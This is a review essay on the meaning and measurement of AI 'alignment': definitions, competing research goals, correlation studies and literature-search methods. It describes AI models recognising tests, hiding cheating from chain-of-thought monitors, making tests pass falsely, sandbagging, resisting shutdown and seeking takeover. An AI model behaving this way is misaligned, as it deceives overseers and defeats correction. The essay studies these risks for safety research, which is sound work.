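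Anthropic's main measure was automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, for example by staging an imminent shutdown, and another judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available at the time. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. However, when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 especially prone to recognising tests, the model became less misaligned as well as less suspicious of being tested. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reports the same trend: more capable models were also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written rules. It adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

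These results are good evidence that simple post-training methods kept working over one generation of more capable models, but much weaker evidence about AI that people cannot supervise. Leike described the work to date as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, similarly calls most models of the time "pretty well aligned" but argues that the misbehaviour found so far had been the easy kind, since the models wrote out their bad reasoning where people could read it. The researcher worried most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because they reward gathering money and influence. Two years earlier the researcher had put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. By November 2025 developers had done so little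 training of this kind that the prediction remained almost untested.

Some of the good news may also owe little to alignment research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that in 2019, when systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values. The article attributes the improved outlook to training on vast quantities of human text, which is also how developers make language models capable.

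Leike's answer to the problem of supervision is to use present methods to produce a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust. That model can then work out how to align superintelligence, so present methods need not work on superintelligence themselves. Human researchers could check the model's work because they would understand it. A commenter on the essay doubted this, because science corrects itself when different people make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The Anthropic researcher also supports the plan, but warns that making the automated researcher trustworthy might already require solving some of the hard problems.

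### Academic work that a narrow definition leaves out

80,000 Hours estimated around 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that such figures were too low. They covered mainly people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and left out academics who studied related problems for other reasons. Research on making systems robust to noise, or on understanding how they reach decisions, might help with advanced AI even if that was not its purpose.

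Leech's model estimates the share $r$ of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety:

$$r = c\,o\,\ell + s\,\ell = \ell\,(c\,o + s)$$

Here $c$ is the share of AI work that concerns capabilities, $o$ the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, $s$ the share of AI work that directly concerns short-term safety, and $\ell$ the share of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. Leech multiplies $r$ by the post's estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then treats each unit of their relevant work as 80% less effective than work aimed at the problem.

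With invented shares of $c = 0.8$, $o = 0.1$, $s = 0.05$ and $\ell = 0.1$, the relevant share is 1.3%. In a field of 90,000 people, that is 1,170 researchers, or 234 after the discount. Leech cites a review of explicit long-term safety work in 2019 that included about 110 AI researchers, so even the heavily discounted academic contribution is about twice as large.

The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With these shares, academia contributes less than the effective altruist side once academic work is discounted by more than about 91%. One commenter thought that the effective altruist side did about 70% of the work by value, which here implies a discount of 96%. Another would not have been too surprised if working without the long-term risk in mind made research 98% less useful. The estimate is also proportional to $\ell$, the share of short-term safety work that helps with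 advanced AI. If $\ell$ is 1% instead of 10%, the 234 researchers become 23. Leech's case for counting academic work therefore relies on the same disputed claim as the case for RLHF, that work on present systems carries over to advanced ones.

Leech also listed nine examples of academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. A commenter replied that the list undercut the argument, because Leech considered two pieces of effective altruist work from 2019 alone more significant than anything on it. Leech said the list was only what had come to mind. After reading the replies, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems fair if the argument is only that the academic contribution is well above zero.

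But relevance is a loose test of whether work belongs to a field. Another commenter pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well supported just because universities employ many people who study animals, even though some of that research bears on which animals can suffer. Leech did not think the larger count should change anyone's priorities much, since safety work would still be tiny compared with investment in capabilities.

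Leech's argument is about which work to include, and using the word "alignment" more broadly would not necessarily bring that work in. Stanford's Center for AI Safety, one of Leech's examples, studied many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment. A bigger total can also hide a shortage in one area. As one reply noted, robustness and alignment are both necessary, so a surplus of academic research on robustness cannot make up for a shortage of research on alignment.

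## The case that the word covers goals that compete

Some researchers go further and argue that progress towards one goal called alignment can set back another. The total amount of "alignment research" could then rise while one of its goals became harder to reach. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view.

### Two questions and three ideals

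A definition of alignment has to specify what is aligned and what it is aligned with. Most public argument is about the second, such as whose values a chatbot should reflect. Jha and colleagues think researchers often disagree about the first as well. LaCroix (2026) adds that a claim of alignment should specify for whom a system is aligned and to what degree.

Jha and colleagues sort the existing definitions of alignment into three ideals. One of these, task reliability, means that an AI does what people want. They define a system as misaligned in this sense whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible, as when a model describes a photograph wrongly. They place instruction tuning and RLHF under this ideal.

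A system fails the ideal of social judiciousness if, in the settings where people use it, its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, can still fail by making its users addicted or polarised. To judge this, researchers have to look at the people and institutions around the model as well as the model itself.

Takeover avoidance concerns the goals of future AI systems much more capable than today's. The paper formally defines a misaligned model as one that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". This definition is wider than the name, since it would also cover a program that was very good at sending spam, but the main worry in the surrounding discussion is clearly loss of control.

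| Ideal | Thing to align | Standard it must meet | Where the feared harm comes from | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | Developers' intentions | No particular threat | Getting wanted behaviour |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | Some outside moral or social standard | Competence or incompetence | Avoiding unwanted effects |
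| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future AI at or above human level | Goals that do not lead to takeover | Competence | Avoiding unwanted effects |

The fourth column explains much of the conflict. A predictive policing program that has learned shallow associations from biased records does harm because it predicts poorly, whereas an AI would have to be extremely capable to seize control. People who worry about the policing program will therefore usually welcome a more capable model, while people who worry about takeover may not.

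Jha and colleagues describe a positive aim, that a system does only what its developers want, and a negative aim, that it does nothing they don't want. The two are logically equivalent, but the paper argues that they differ in what developers can check, because testing a fixed task is much easier than testing for every way a system might go wrong. For example, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people, despite the progress that reasoning models had made in mathematics.

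The gap is wider than the formulas show. A chatbot that refuses every request satisfies both, because it never does anything unwanted, but nobody would call it reliable. If the positive aim is to do the things developers want, the formula should be $W(a) \to D(a)$, and a system can satisfy that formula while also doing things developers don't want.

Their first ideal is also very broad. Christiano separates understanding a request from acting on it, and would count much of task reliability as capability. On that view, a clash between task reliability and takeover avoidance is real, but it is the familiar one between capability and safety. Only people who call both goals alignment will see it as a conflict within alignment.

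### Theories that would make alignment one thing

Two years earlier, Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, drew on Jha's internal writing at the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, to list six problems that various people call "the alignment problem":

- P1: avoiding takeover by AI agents that come to pursue goals of their own
- P2: making sure people can understand how an AI processes information or reasons
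- P3: making AI good at solving problems as its user or designer specified them
- P4: making AI enhance people's agency instead of eroding it
- P5: making advanced AI agents learn a human utility function, a complete ranking of outcomes by how much people value them
- P6: making AI lead to good long-term outcomes for society as a whole

Grietzer mainly objects that people who speak of a single alignment problem assume that one of the six problems is key to solving the others, and that the shared name makes this assumption hard to see. Mainstream researchers treat progress on P3 as alignment work, while people worried about takeover dismiss it as capabilities research passed off as safety work. Grietzer wants both groups to say how they think progress on P3 affects P1.

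The essay's main example is a view it calls the "Berkeley Model", after work at a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s. In this model, an advanced AI agent either has a human utility function or is motivated to take over. Teaching an AI human values is then practically necessary for avoiding takeover and practically sufficient for a good future. If the Berkeley Model were right, alignment would be close to a single quantity, because progress on P5 would be progress on everything that mattered.

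Grietzer rejects three of its assumptions. It treats the technical problem of giving an AI values as separate from the political problem of choosing them, although some values may be much easier to train into a machine than others. It also treats learning human values as the central difficulty. But people can be good friends without knowing everything their friends care about, and a deceptive AI might understand human values perfectly and not care about them. Finally, it leaves out the market and political pressures that shape which systems companies build. An AI fully controlled by its owner could still pursue the owner's profit at the public's expense.

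One commenter defended the broad label by comparing it to "ethics", which covers everything from organ donation rules to whether moral claims can be true, and still tells a listener something useful. This is a good defence of "alignment" as the name of a field, but it doesn't help much with alignment as a measurement. Nobody reports a new method's effect on "ethics" as a single score, and the parts of such a score would have to be much more closely related than the topics in a field.

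### What annotators measure

Researchers who agree to align only a language model's replies may still measure different things. Kirk and colleagues, who compared alignment to an "empty signifier", propose a framework with two choices for people who build a dataset. The first is whether to look for something broad, such as which reply is better, or something specific, such as honesty. The second is whether to define those terms in detailed guidelines or, in what they call the descriptive approach, let annotators interpret them as they see fit.

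Existing work covers all four combinations. A public website that asks visitors which of two chatbots gave the better answer is broad and descriptive. OpenAI's early work on summaries asked a broad question, which summary is best, but told annotators in detail what a good summary does. For WebGPT, OpenAI specified helpfulness and gave contractors a video and instructions to reduce ambiguity. Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness as its targets but mostly let crowdworkers decide what the words meant. In one study, researchers asked annotators whether an edit improved a reply's "alignment with human values" without defining the phrase.

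These choices change the data. Suppose five annotators read a joke about religion and three call it harmful. A team using the prescriptive approach might take the majority vote, label the joke harmful, and treat the other two answers as errors. A team using the descriptive approach would keep all five answers, and might find that they vary with the annotators' religions. A developer could train a model on either dataset and call the model aligned, but the two models might respond differently to similar jokes.

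Kirk and colleagues do not rank the four approaches. They expect less disagreement in extreme cases, since annotators presumably don't need instructions to know that a model should not seek to harm people. Disputes over definitions may therefore matter less for preventing a takeover than for judging jokes. However, annotators can judge only the behavior they see, and a model planning a takeover would try to hide it.

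### Where the goals pull apart

Jha and colleagues' clearest example of a conflict is hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as if they were facts. People concerned with social judiciousness want to reduce it because models spread misinformation from their training data. People concerned with takeover may object because reducing it makes the model more competent. If a model had a hidden aim, a more accurate picture of the world and its own situation could help it recognise tests, evade oversight or deliberately underperform when people checked it for dangerous abilities.

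Whether this raises the risk depends on what else the training changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of having such a hidden aim and a 10% chance of succeeding if it does, so the total risk is 0.5%. If training against hallucination raises the chance of success to 12% and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 0.6%. If the same training also makes the model more honest and cuts the chance of a hidden aim to 4%, the risk falls to 0.48%. The training method matters too, because a model that learns to admit ignorance gains less knowledge than one that learns to recall more facts. Jha and colleagues have no measurements of this conflict and list it as a question for future research.

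In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured a related conflict, between truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, in an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with hallucination, then pushed the activity the opposite way. Without a push, the model scored 14.4 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 0.8% of the time on the AdvBench benchmark. A medium push raised the truthfulness score to 20.2 and the success rate of those attempts to 27.9%. The strongest push raised them to 26.1 and 74.8%.

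Truthfulness and refusal seem to trade off because some of the same internal components take part in both hallucination and refusal. When Mahmoud and colleagues protected the features involved in refusal during further training, the model kept refusing and did not hallucinate more. This suggests that the trade-off came from how the model stored the two behaviours, and that better methods can reduce it. The experiment tested a conflict between truthfulness and refusal, so it is not evidence about takeover.

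The second conflict concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A coding model might write, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll make the test pass anyway", and then do so. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Both earn the same reward unless something else catches the cheating. The developer gets reasoning that will not alarm users, but overseers may lose their best warning of misconduct.

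This conflict has better support than the first. Jha and colleagues cite 2025 work by OpenAI that found such training can make a model hide its intent. The claim that a more capable model would hide a plan to take control, as present models hide cheating on a test, still rests on argument, because experiments on present models cannot show what a far more capable model would do.

In another of their examples, a developer tries to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, by giving a model better access to facts. Users with pseudoscientific theories would then get an honest answer. But the same access might make a scheming model more aware of its situation, and a company gains power over its users if its model can overrule their beliefs. Goals can conflict even within one ideal, such as justice. Facial recognition that works badly on people with darker skin is unjust,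 but if the police use the software, making it more accurate could expose the same people to more surveillance.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe another conflict. An AI with human-level general abilities that faithfully followed instructions would be less likely to act against people, but more useful to anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk of misuse, although in principle they don't have to. This argument, too, is mainly about future systems.

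### Whether the goals mostly converge

Jha and colleagues deny that any single ideal could unite the three. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which cannot both be true of one object, unlike "red" and "square". The comparison overstates their case, because one AI could be reliable, good for society and not power-seeking all at once. Some of the work that might produce such an AI does advance one ideal while setting back another, but a drug can also help the heart and harm the liver without making health an incoherent goal.

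A more modest objection is that the goals can conflict but rarely do. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects serve several goals. Filtering harmful material out of training data, for example, may help with both takeover and social harms with little loss of usefulness. Independent evaluations may help too, but officials who don't know the difference between the goals might order a test for self-replication when they are worried about demographic bias. Jha and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims the goals are broadly compatible must argue for it, and they have not found such an argument in the published literature.

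This reply is too hasty, because ordering the wrong test is a misunderstanding that officials could fix by ordering both. A few examples of conflict also can't show that conflict is common, so both sides have to prove their claims.

There is now some evidence for convergence. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from sycophancy to sabotage, and had another AI model score the results. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. A single factor, the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models, accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next factor accounted for 7.8%.

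The exception was self-preservation, which had almost no relation to the general factor (a loading of −0.113 on a scale from −1 to 1). This makes the general score harder to use as a sign of safety from takeover, although strategic deception, which also matters for takeover, followed the general factor very closely (0.963). Petrova and Burden warn that 24 models is a small sample for studying 37 behaviours, and that the pattern may arise because developers train for many goals at once. The general factor also correlated with capability (0.72).

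Results from other samples look less unified. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that one factor fitted poorly, explaining 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. One of the three, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to the factor that included TruthfulQA. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found an average correlation of 0.107 between alignment tests across the company's own models, which is weak but more than chance would produce. They write that alignment is "not obviously a single measurable quantity".

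These percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different tests and different models. A sample that runs from weak models to strong ones will tend to show a large general factor, since strong models do better at nearly everything. A general factor also doesn't rule out conflict between goals. Pupils who are good at mathematics are often good at reading too, but time spent on one still leaves less time for the other.

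Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they changed the training. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The new model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests, which covered areas such as deception, scheming and health advice. It did significantly worse on three. It did no worse on tests of capability, but it refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the model with ordinary training. When the researchers limited the added conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

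This is good evidence that several goals can advance together, but the same paper also supports treating them separately. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, which many companies would call alignment. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly.

Combining the goals into one score hides such differences. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) adds a model's helpfulness and honesty scores, subtracts its percentage of unsafe replies, and divides by three. In an invented example, a model with 70 for helpfulness, 50 for honesty and 30% unsafe replies scores 30. A model with the same honesty score, but 90 for helpfulness and 50% unsafe replies, also scores 30.

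The last objection is that Jha and colleagues make claims about a research field without counting papers, surveying researchers or running experiments. They answer that researchers must know what the competing goals are before they can measure a conflict between them. Citation data, for instance, can show that two communities are separate but not that their aims clash. This is a fair defence of starting with definitions, and definitions and quotations are the right kind of evidence for the claim that "alignment" has several meanings.

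It is a weaker defence of the claim that realistic work on one goal can set back another, because that claim is about what happens to models. Researchers also do not need this particular classification to test the claim. Mahmoud and colleagues measured a trade-off after defining only truthfulness and refusal. To test the hallucination argument, a team could apply a method that reduces hallucination and measure whether the model also becomes better at recognising tests, hiding information and deliberately underperforming, and whether it becomes more likely to do these things.

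## What a literature search for "alignment" finds and misses

Someone measuring how much research serves one of these goals will probably start by searching a database for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contain certain terms, then read the results and discard the irrelevant ones. A search for "alignment" returns many papers that have nothing to do with AI safety and misses safety papers that use other words. Systematic reviews give some idea of the size of both errors because they report how many papers remained after each stage of a search.

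### Papers that use the word for something else

*Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) is about finding words whose use differs between two collections of text. "Harlem", for example, can mean a New York neighbourhood or a basketball team. The paper's section "Shortcomings of the alignment approach" could be mistaken for criticism of AI alignment, but the approach it criticises maps the word vectors from one collection onto those from the other and looks for words whose two vectors are still far apart. Its shortcoming is that the mapping is chosen to bring the two vectors for every word close together, including words whose use has changed.

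Biologists align protein sequences by lining up the parts that two proteins share, so a search for "alignment" in a database that covers all of science also returns their papers. Many databases let a searcher type "align*" to find "aligned", "aligning" and "alignment", but this also matches any abstract that contains a phrase like "our results align with earlier work". It does not match "misalignment", because that word begins with different letters.

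Adding a second word to the search term still leaves unrelated papers in the results. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for work on value alignment. They limited the results to computer science because the phrase also matched papers from engineering and mathematics. They then had to remove papers that used "values" in a sense unrelated to ethics.

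Reviewers can usually recognise such papers from their titles, but post-training papers take more judgment. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) cites a 2024 paper on "popularity-aligned" language models, which predict responses to trends on social media. That paper has little to do with safety, but one that uses similar training to make a model refuse dangerous requests may have a very similar abstract. A searcher who accepts the broad use of "alignment" might want both.

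### How many results reviewers keep

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science in November 2023. To match, a paper had to contain a term for the field, such as "AI" or "reinforcement learning"; at least one of "safe*", "robust*" or "align*"; and a word connected with building, running or retiring a system, such as "model*" or "online". After removing duplicates, the reviewers had 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading, they kept 383 of the 2,783, or 14%.

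Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, began with 34,213 papers, mostly from conferences on machine learning, language processing and human–computer interaction. A keyword search reduced these to 2,136, and the reviewers kept 411. Their stated exclusions include entity alignment (matching records of the same person or place in different databases), cross-lingual alignment and multi-modal alignment. The appendix lists twelve groups of search terms, including "model" and "understand", and according to the paper one match was enough. That rule would have let through nearly every machine learning paper, yet only 6% passed. The reviewers must therefore have combined the groups in some way they do not explain, so another team could not repeat the keyword search exactly.

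Dönmez and Falenska searched 37,260 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for seven keywords, including "alignment", "value" and "feedback". They required at least two keywords because a trial on 100 papers suggested that this best balanced relevance and quantity. They left out "norm", which matched too many irrelevant papers, presumably because it is also the mathematical term for a vector's length. The search found 1,089 papers. A program sorted these into 20 topics, and the researchers discarded the topics that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or writing code. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged that 497 were about alignment. Of these, 281 concerned the study's narrower subject, socially desirable behaviour in text models.

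In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers that cited any of four well-known works on training models with human preferences, including the InstructGPT paper. They kept 94.

| Review | Papers screened | Papers kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783 | 383 | 14% |
| Smart and colleagues | 576 | 94 | 16% |
| McKinlay and colleagues | 734 | 128 | 17% |
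| Shen and colleagues | 2,136 | 411 | 19% |
| Dönmez and Falenska | 1,089 | 497 | 46% |

The last column is only a rough measure of precision, and an even rougher measure of how much the ambiguity of "alignment" lowers it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not report how many of the papers they rejected had matched "align*" and how many only "safe*" or "robust*". Reviewers also reject papers that are on the right subject, and these count as failures in the table although a clearer word would not have changed the decisions. McKinlay and colleagues kept a paper only if it both tried to define value alignment and discussed the difficulty of achieving it. Smart and colleagues dropped papers that mentioned value alignment in passing, and say that they also limited their sample because annotation took so long. Shen and colleagues excluded work on attacks against AI models and defences against them, which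 many people would call safety research.

The figure for Dönmez and Falenska is probably higher because of the two-keyword rule, an archive with no biology in it, and an easier test. A paper only had to be about alignment in some sense that concerns AI behaviour.

### Relevant papers that never use the word

A search for "AI alignment" misses two early remarks about the dangers of machines, because both are decades older than the phrase. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt must check that its goal is the one they want. Shen and colleagues treat this as an early description of the alignment problem. Jha and colleagues trace the fear of a machine takeover back further, to Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines might "take control".

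The search misses newer papers because the field has split into specialities with their own names. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists 114 safety terms taken from surveys of the field. They include "scalable oversight" (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check), "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test), "corrigibility" (accepting correction) and "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the task). "Interpretability" and "AI robustness" are also on the list, but "alignment" by itself is not. A paper on any of the listed subjects can describe its experiment fully without using the word "alignment".

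A long keyword list can find most of the papers it is meant to find, at least in a test that favors it. Roytburg and Miller's list found 68 of 75 known safety papers (90.7%). However, those papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so they were especially likely to contain those keywords. The list would probably do worse on safety work by people outside the group those surveys cover.

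The same test gave a false positive rate of 41.3%. At that rate, using the list to search an archive of 10,000 papers, 300 of them about safety, would find 272 of the 300 but also match about 4,000 others, for a precision of 6%. But in practice, the list and 102 terms for AI ethics together matched only 12% of the 102,329 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected. Most of the false positives in the test were therefore probably ethics papers that contained a safety term.

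McKinlay and colleagues selected 128 papers from their search, then inspected 75 more from those papers' bibliographies and kept 44. The search's recall was 74% if the resulting 172 papers are all the relevant ones that exist, and lower if there are others. Some of the 44 may have been missing from Scopus or had the wrong subject label, so the search terms may not explain the whole gap.

A search misses any work that its databases don't contain, whatever terms it uses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that the databases they searched leave out most preprints and all the discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the writing about AI takeover appears.

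### An error nobody seems to have measured

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of "alignment" in abstracts that separates its meanings, or measured how much error this word alone causes. A raw count would be easy to produce but hard to interpret, because the field has grown so fast. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the machine learning conference ICLR accepted 198 papers in 2017 and about nineteen times as many in 2025. If 5% of them had mentioned alignment in both years, the count would have risen from about 10 to about 190 even though the word had become no more common. Dividing by the total number of papers would correct for this, but it wouldn't show whether a rising share came from research on image captioning, chatbots or AI takeover.

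To measure the word's own effect, a researcher would have to record why each paper failed and also read some papers that the search did not return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an archive holds 10,000 papers and 1,000 of them contain "alignment". A reviewer who is interested in takeover avoidance keeps 150 and sorts the other 850 as follows:

- 400 use the word for embeddings, translation, proteins or something else unrelated to AI behaviour
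- 250 describe post-training meant to make a product more useful
- 80 mention takeover only in passing
- 120 are about takeover, but are in a language the reviewer cannot read or fail some other rule of the review

The reviewer keeps 150 of the 1,000 results (15%), but 270 are about takeover, so the search's precision is 27%. Other meanings of "alignment" account for 650 of the 850 rejections, or 400 if the reviewer counts post-training as alignment. Without those 650 papers, the search would have returned 350 results with a precision of 77%.

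To estimate recall, the reviewer reads a random 500 of the 9,000 papers that do not contain the word and finds that 10, or 2%, are about takeover. This suggests that the search missed about 180 such papers and that its recall is 60% (270 of 450). The estimate is uncertain because it depends on so few papers. If the sample had contained 5 of them, the estimated recall would have been 75%, and if it had contained 15, it would have been 50%. Reviewers seldom do this check, perhaps because it is tedious to read hundreds of irrelevant abstracts for such an uncertain answer.

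### Why following citations does not repair the search

Following citations recovers some papers that keyword searches miss. McKinlay and colleagues took 75 papers from bibliographies and kept 44, a much higher rate than for their database search. However, they had picked those 75 because the papers looked relevant or because many of the other papers cited them.

The results depend heavily on which papers the search starts from. The four that Smart and colleagues used are as important to people who build commercial chatbots as to people who study values. Somebody who improves a shopping assistant with RLHF has good reason to cite the InstructGPT paper, and so does somebody who thinks RLHF will teach models to deceive. The citation doesn't show which kind of alignment either person is working on.

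A search can also find papers from only one research community. Roytburg and Miller studied this indirectly by looking at co-authorship. They took 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and labelled each author as safety or ethics by the keywords in that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors with the same label. A chain of co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors in five steps, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

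The divide is less complete than these figures suggest. About half of the 4,564 authors had matched keywords from both lists. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were linked within five steps, a lower share than for mixed pairs, so part of the distance comes from ethics researchers working in scattered groups. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that people may read and cite the other side's work without collaborating with it. Still, researchers tend to know and cite the work of their collaborators, so a citation search that starts from papers on deceptive AI may take a long time to reach a relevant paper on accountability.

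Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, combined citations with keywords. They used a map that groups papers into clusters by the citations between them, and found 42 clusters of mostly AI research in which at least 5% of the papers contained a term such as "reward learning" or "AI alignment". They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then to 8 by reading a sample of abstracts. This method can find a safety paper that contains none of the keywords if enough other papers in its cluster do.

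Searching by cluster also misses relevant papers in clusters that are mostly about other topics. Toner and Acharya dropped five clusters at the last step, containing 2,775 papers, of which about 530 were relevant by their estimates. They also warn that some work on reward learning is probably in clusters about ordinary reinforcement learning, which their search did not cover.

### Searching by meaning

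Embeddings can find related papers that use different words. A program turns each abstract into a vector and looks for others with similar vectors, so a paper on "sandbagging" can turn up near one on "deliberate underperformance". This works well for separating papers on proteins from papers on chatbots, because their abstracts share little besides the word "alignment", but less well within research on chatbots. Dönmez and Falenska used embeddings to sort their papers into topics and removed the irrelevant topics, but annotators still rejected 293 of the remaining 790 papers, or 37%. The researchers do not say how many relevant papers they lost by removing topics.

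A language model can read each abstract and apply a definition. Roytburg and Miller gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the 11,831 papers that matched their keywords and asked whether each was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. It kept 6,442. In a check of 120 decisions, two people agreed with each other 111 times, and the model agreed with one of them 109 times and the other 113 times, so it was about as consistent as a human reader. The check covered only papers that had passed the keyword search, so it could not find any that the keywords had missed. The model also kept 98% of the matches from ICLR but only 53% of those from NeurIPS. These conferences publish similar research, so the difference may come from how the researchers collected or processed the records.

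A search that uses a language model to classify papers still needs a definition of AI safety, which has to go in the prompt. Roytburg and Miller told their model to accept, as AI safety, a new method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content. Someone who cares only about AI takeover would have told it to reject many such papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also has to choose what counts as AI safety for its classifier, which learned from keyword rules that were at least 74% precise.

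None of these methods can recover information that an abstract leaves out. When Dönmez and Falenska's annotators recorded what the work in each paper was meant to align, they used the label "underspecified" most often.

### A worked query

Keyword searches remain useful because anyone can repeat them and see why they returned a paper. The following query is meant to find research on takeover avoidance. An asterisk stands for any word ending.

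```
A = "artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning"
    OR "language model*" OR "AI agent*"
B = "AI alignment" OR "deceptive alignment" OR "scalable oversight"
    OR "reward hacking" OR "power-seeking" OR corrigib*
    OR sandbagging OR scheming
C = (align* OR misalign*) within five words of
    (goal* OR intent* OR value*)
D = "entity alignment" OR "word alignment" OR "cross-lingual"
    OR "multi-modal" OR protein*

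Search: A AND (B OR (C AND NOT D))
```

A paper must mention AI and then either contain a specialist safety term or use "align" close to a word such as "goal". The exclusions in D apply only to papers that got in through C. Five invented abstracts show what happens:

| Abstract | Result | Right for takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| "Cross-lingual alignment of intent labels in language models" | Excluded by D | Yes |
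| "Language models fail tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging" | Returned through B | Yes |
| "Scheming by language models is equally common in Hindi and English after cross-lingual training" | Returned through B | Yes |
| "Aligning language models with shopper intent raises sales" | Returned through C | No |
| "A language model told its monitor that it had finished a task it had abandoned" | Missed | No |

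If D applied to the whole query, the search would lose the paper on scheming because it contains "cross-lingual". The other two errors are harder to fix. Adding "human feedback" to D would remove many papers like the one on shoppers, but also papers on whether RLHF teaches models to hide their aims. Adding "monitor*" to B would catch the paper on the abandoned task, but also a great many papers on using machine learning to monitor factory equipment. A searcher can judge whether to add a new term by reading a sample of the papers it brings in.

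## How counts of AI safety papers depend on the definition

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles were published from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. In a 2026 count of papers at three large machine learning conferences, the share was 4.2%, even though the count used a narrower definition of safety. The conference share is higher mainly because it covers later years.

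### What ETO counts as safety

ETO, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines safety research as work mainly about making AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world use with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes alignment with human values and intentions, bias, explainability, robustness to noisy or malicious inputs, monitoring deployed systems, and training the people who use them. ETO made the definition broad to capture many plausible ideas of safety, and warns that its figures may not reflect narrower ones.

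ETO's definition also usually excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, privacy research, and moral argument about what fairness is. Research agendas don't count either, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. These rules exclude some work that people worried about takeover would consider central to the field, such as the 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, one of the first papers to use "alignment" in its safety sense. ETO's total is therefore not quite an upper limit on research into takeover avoidance, although it should include experiments that test models for hidden goals.

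Whether ETO counts a post-training paper as AI safety research may depend on how the researchers describe their purpose. The goal in the InstructGPT paper was to align a model with its users' intentions, which fits ETO's definition well. Wei and colleagues presented similar training as a way to score higher on unfamiliar tasks, and ETO considers papers less likely to qualify if their case rests on benchmark gains.

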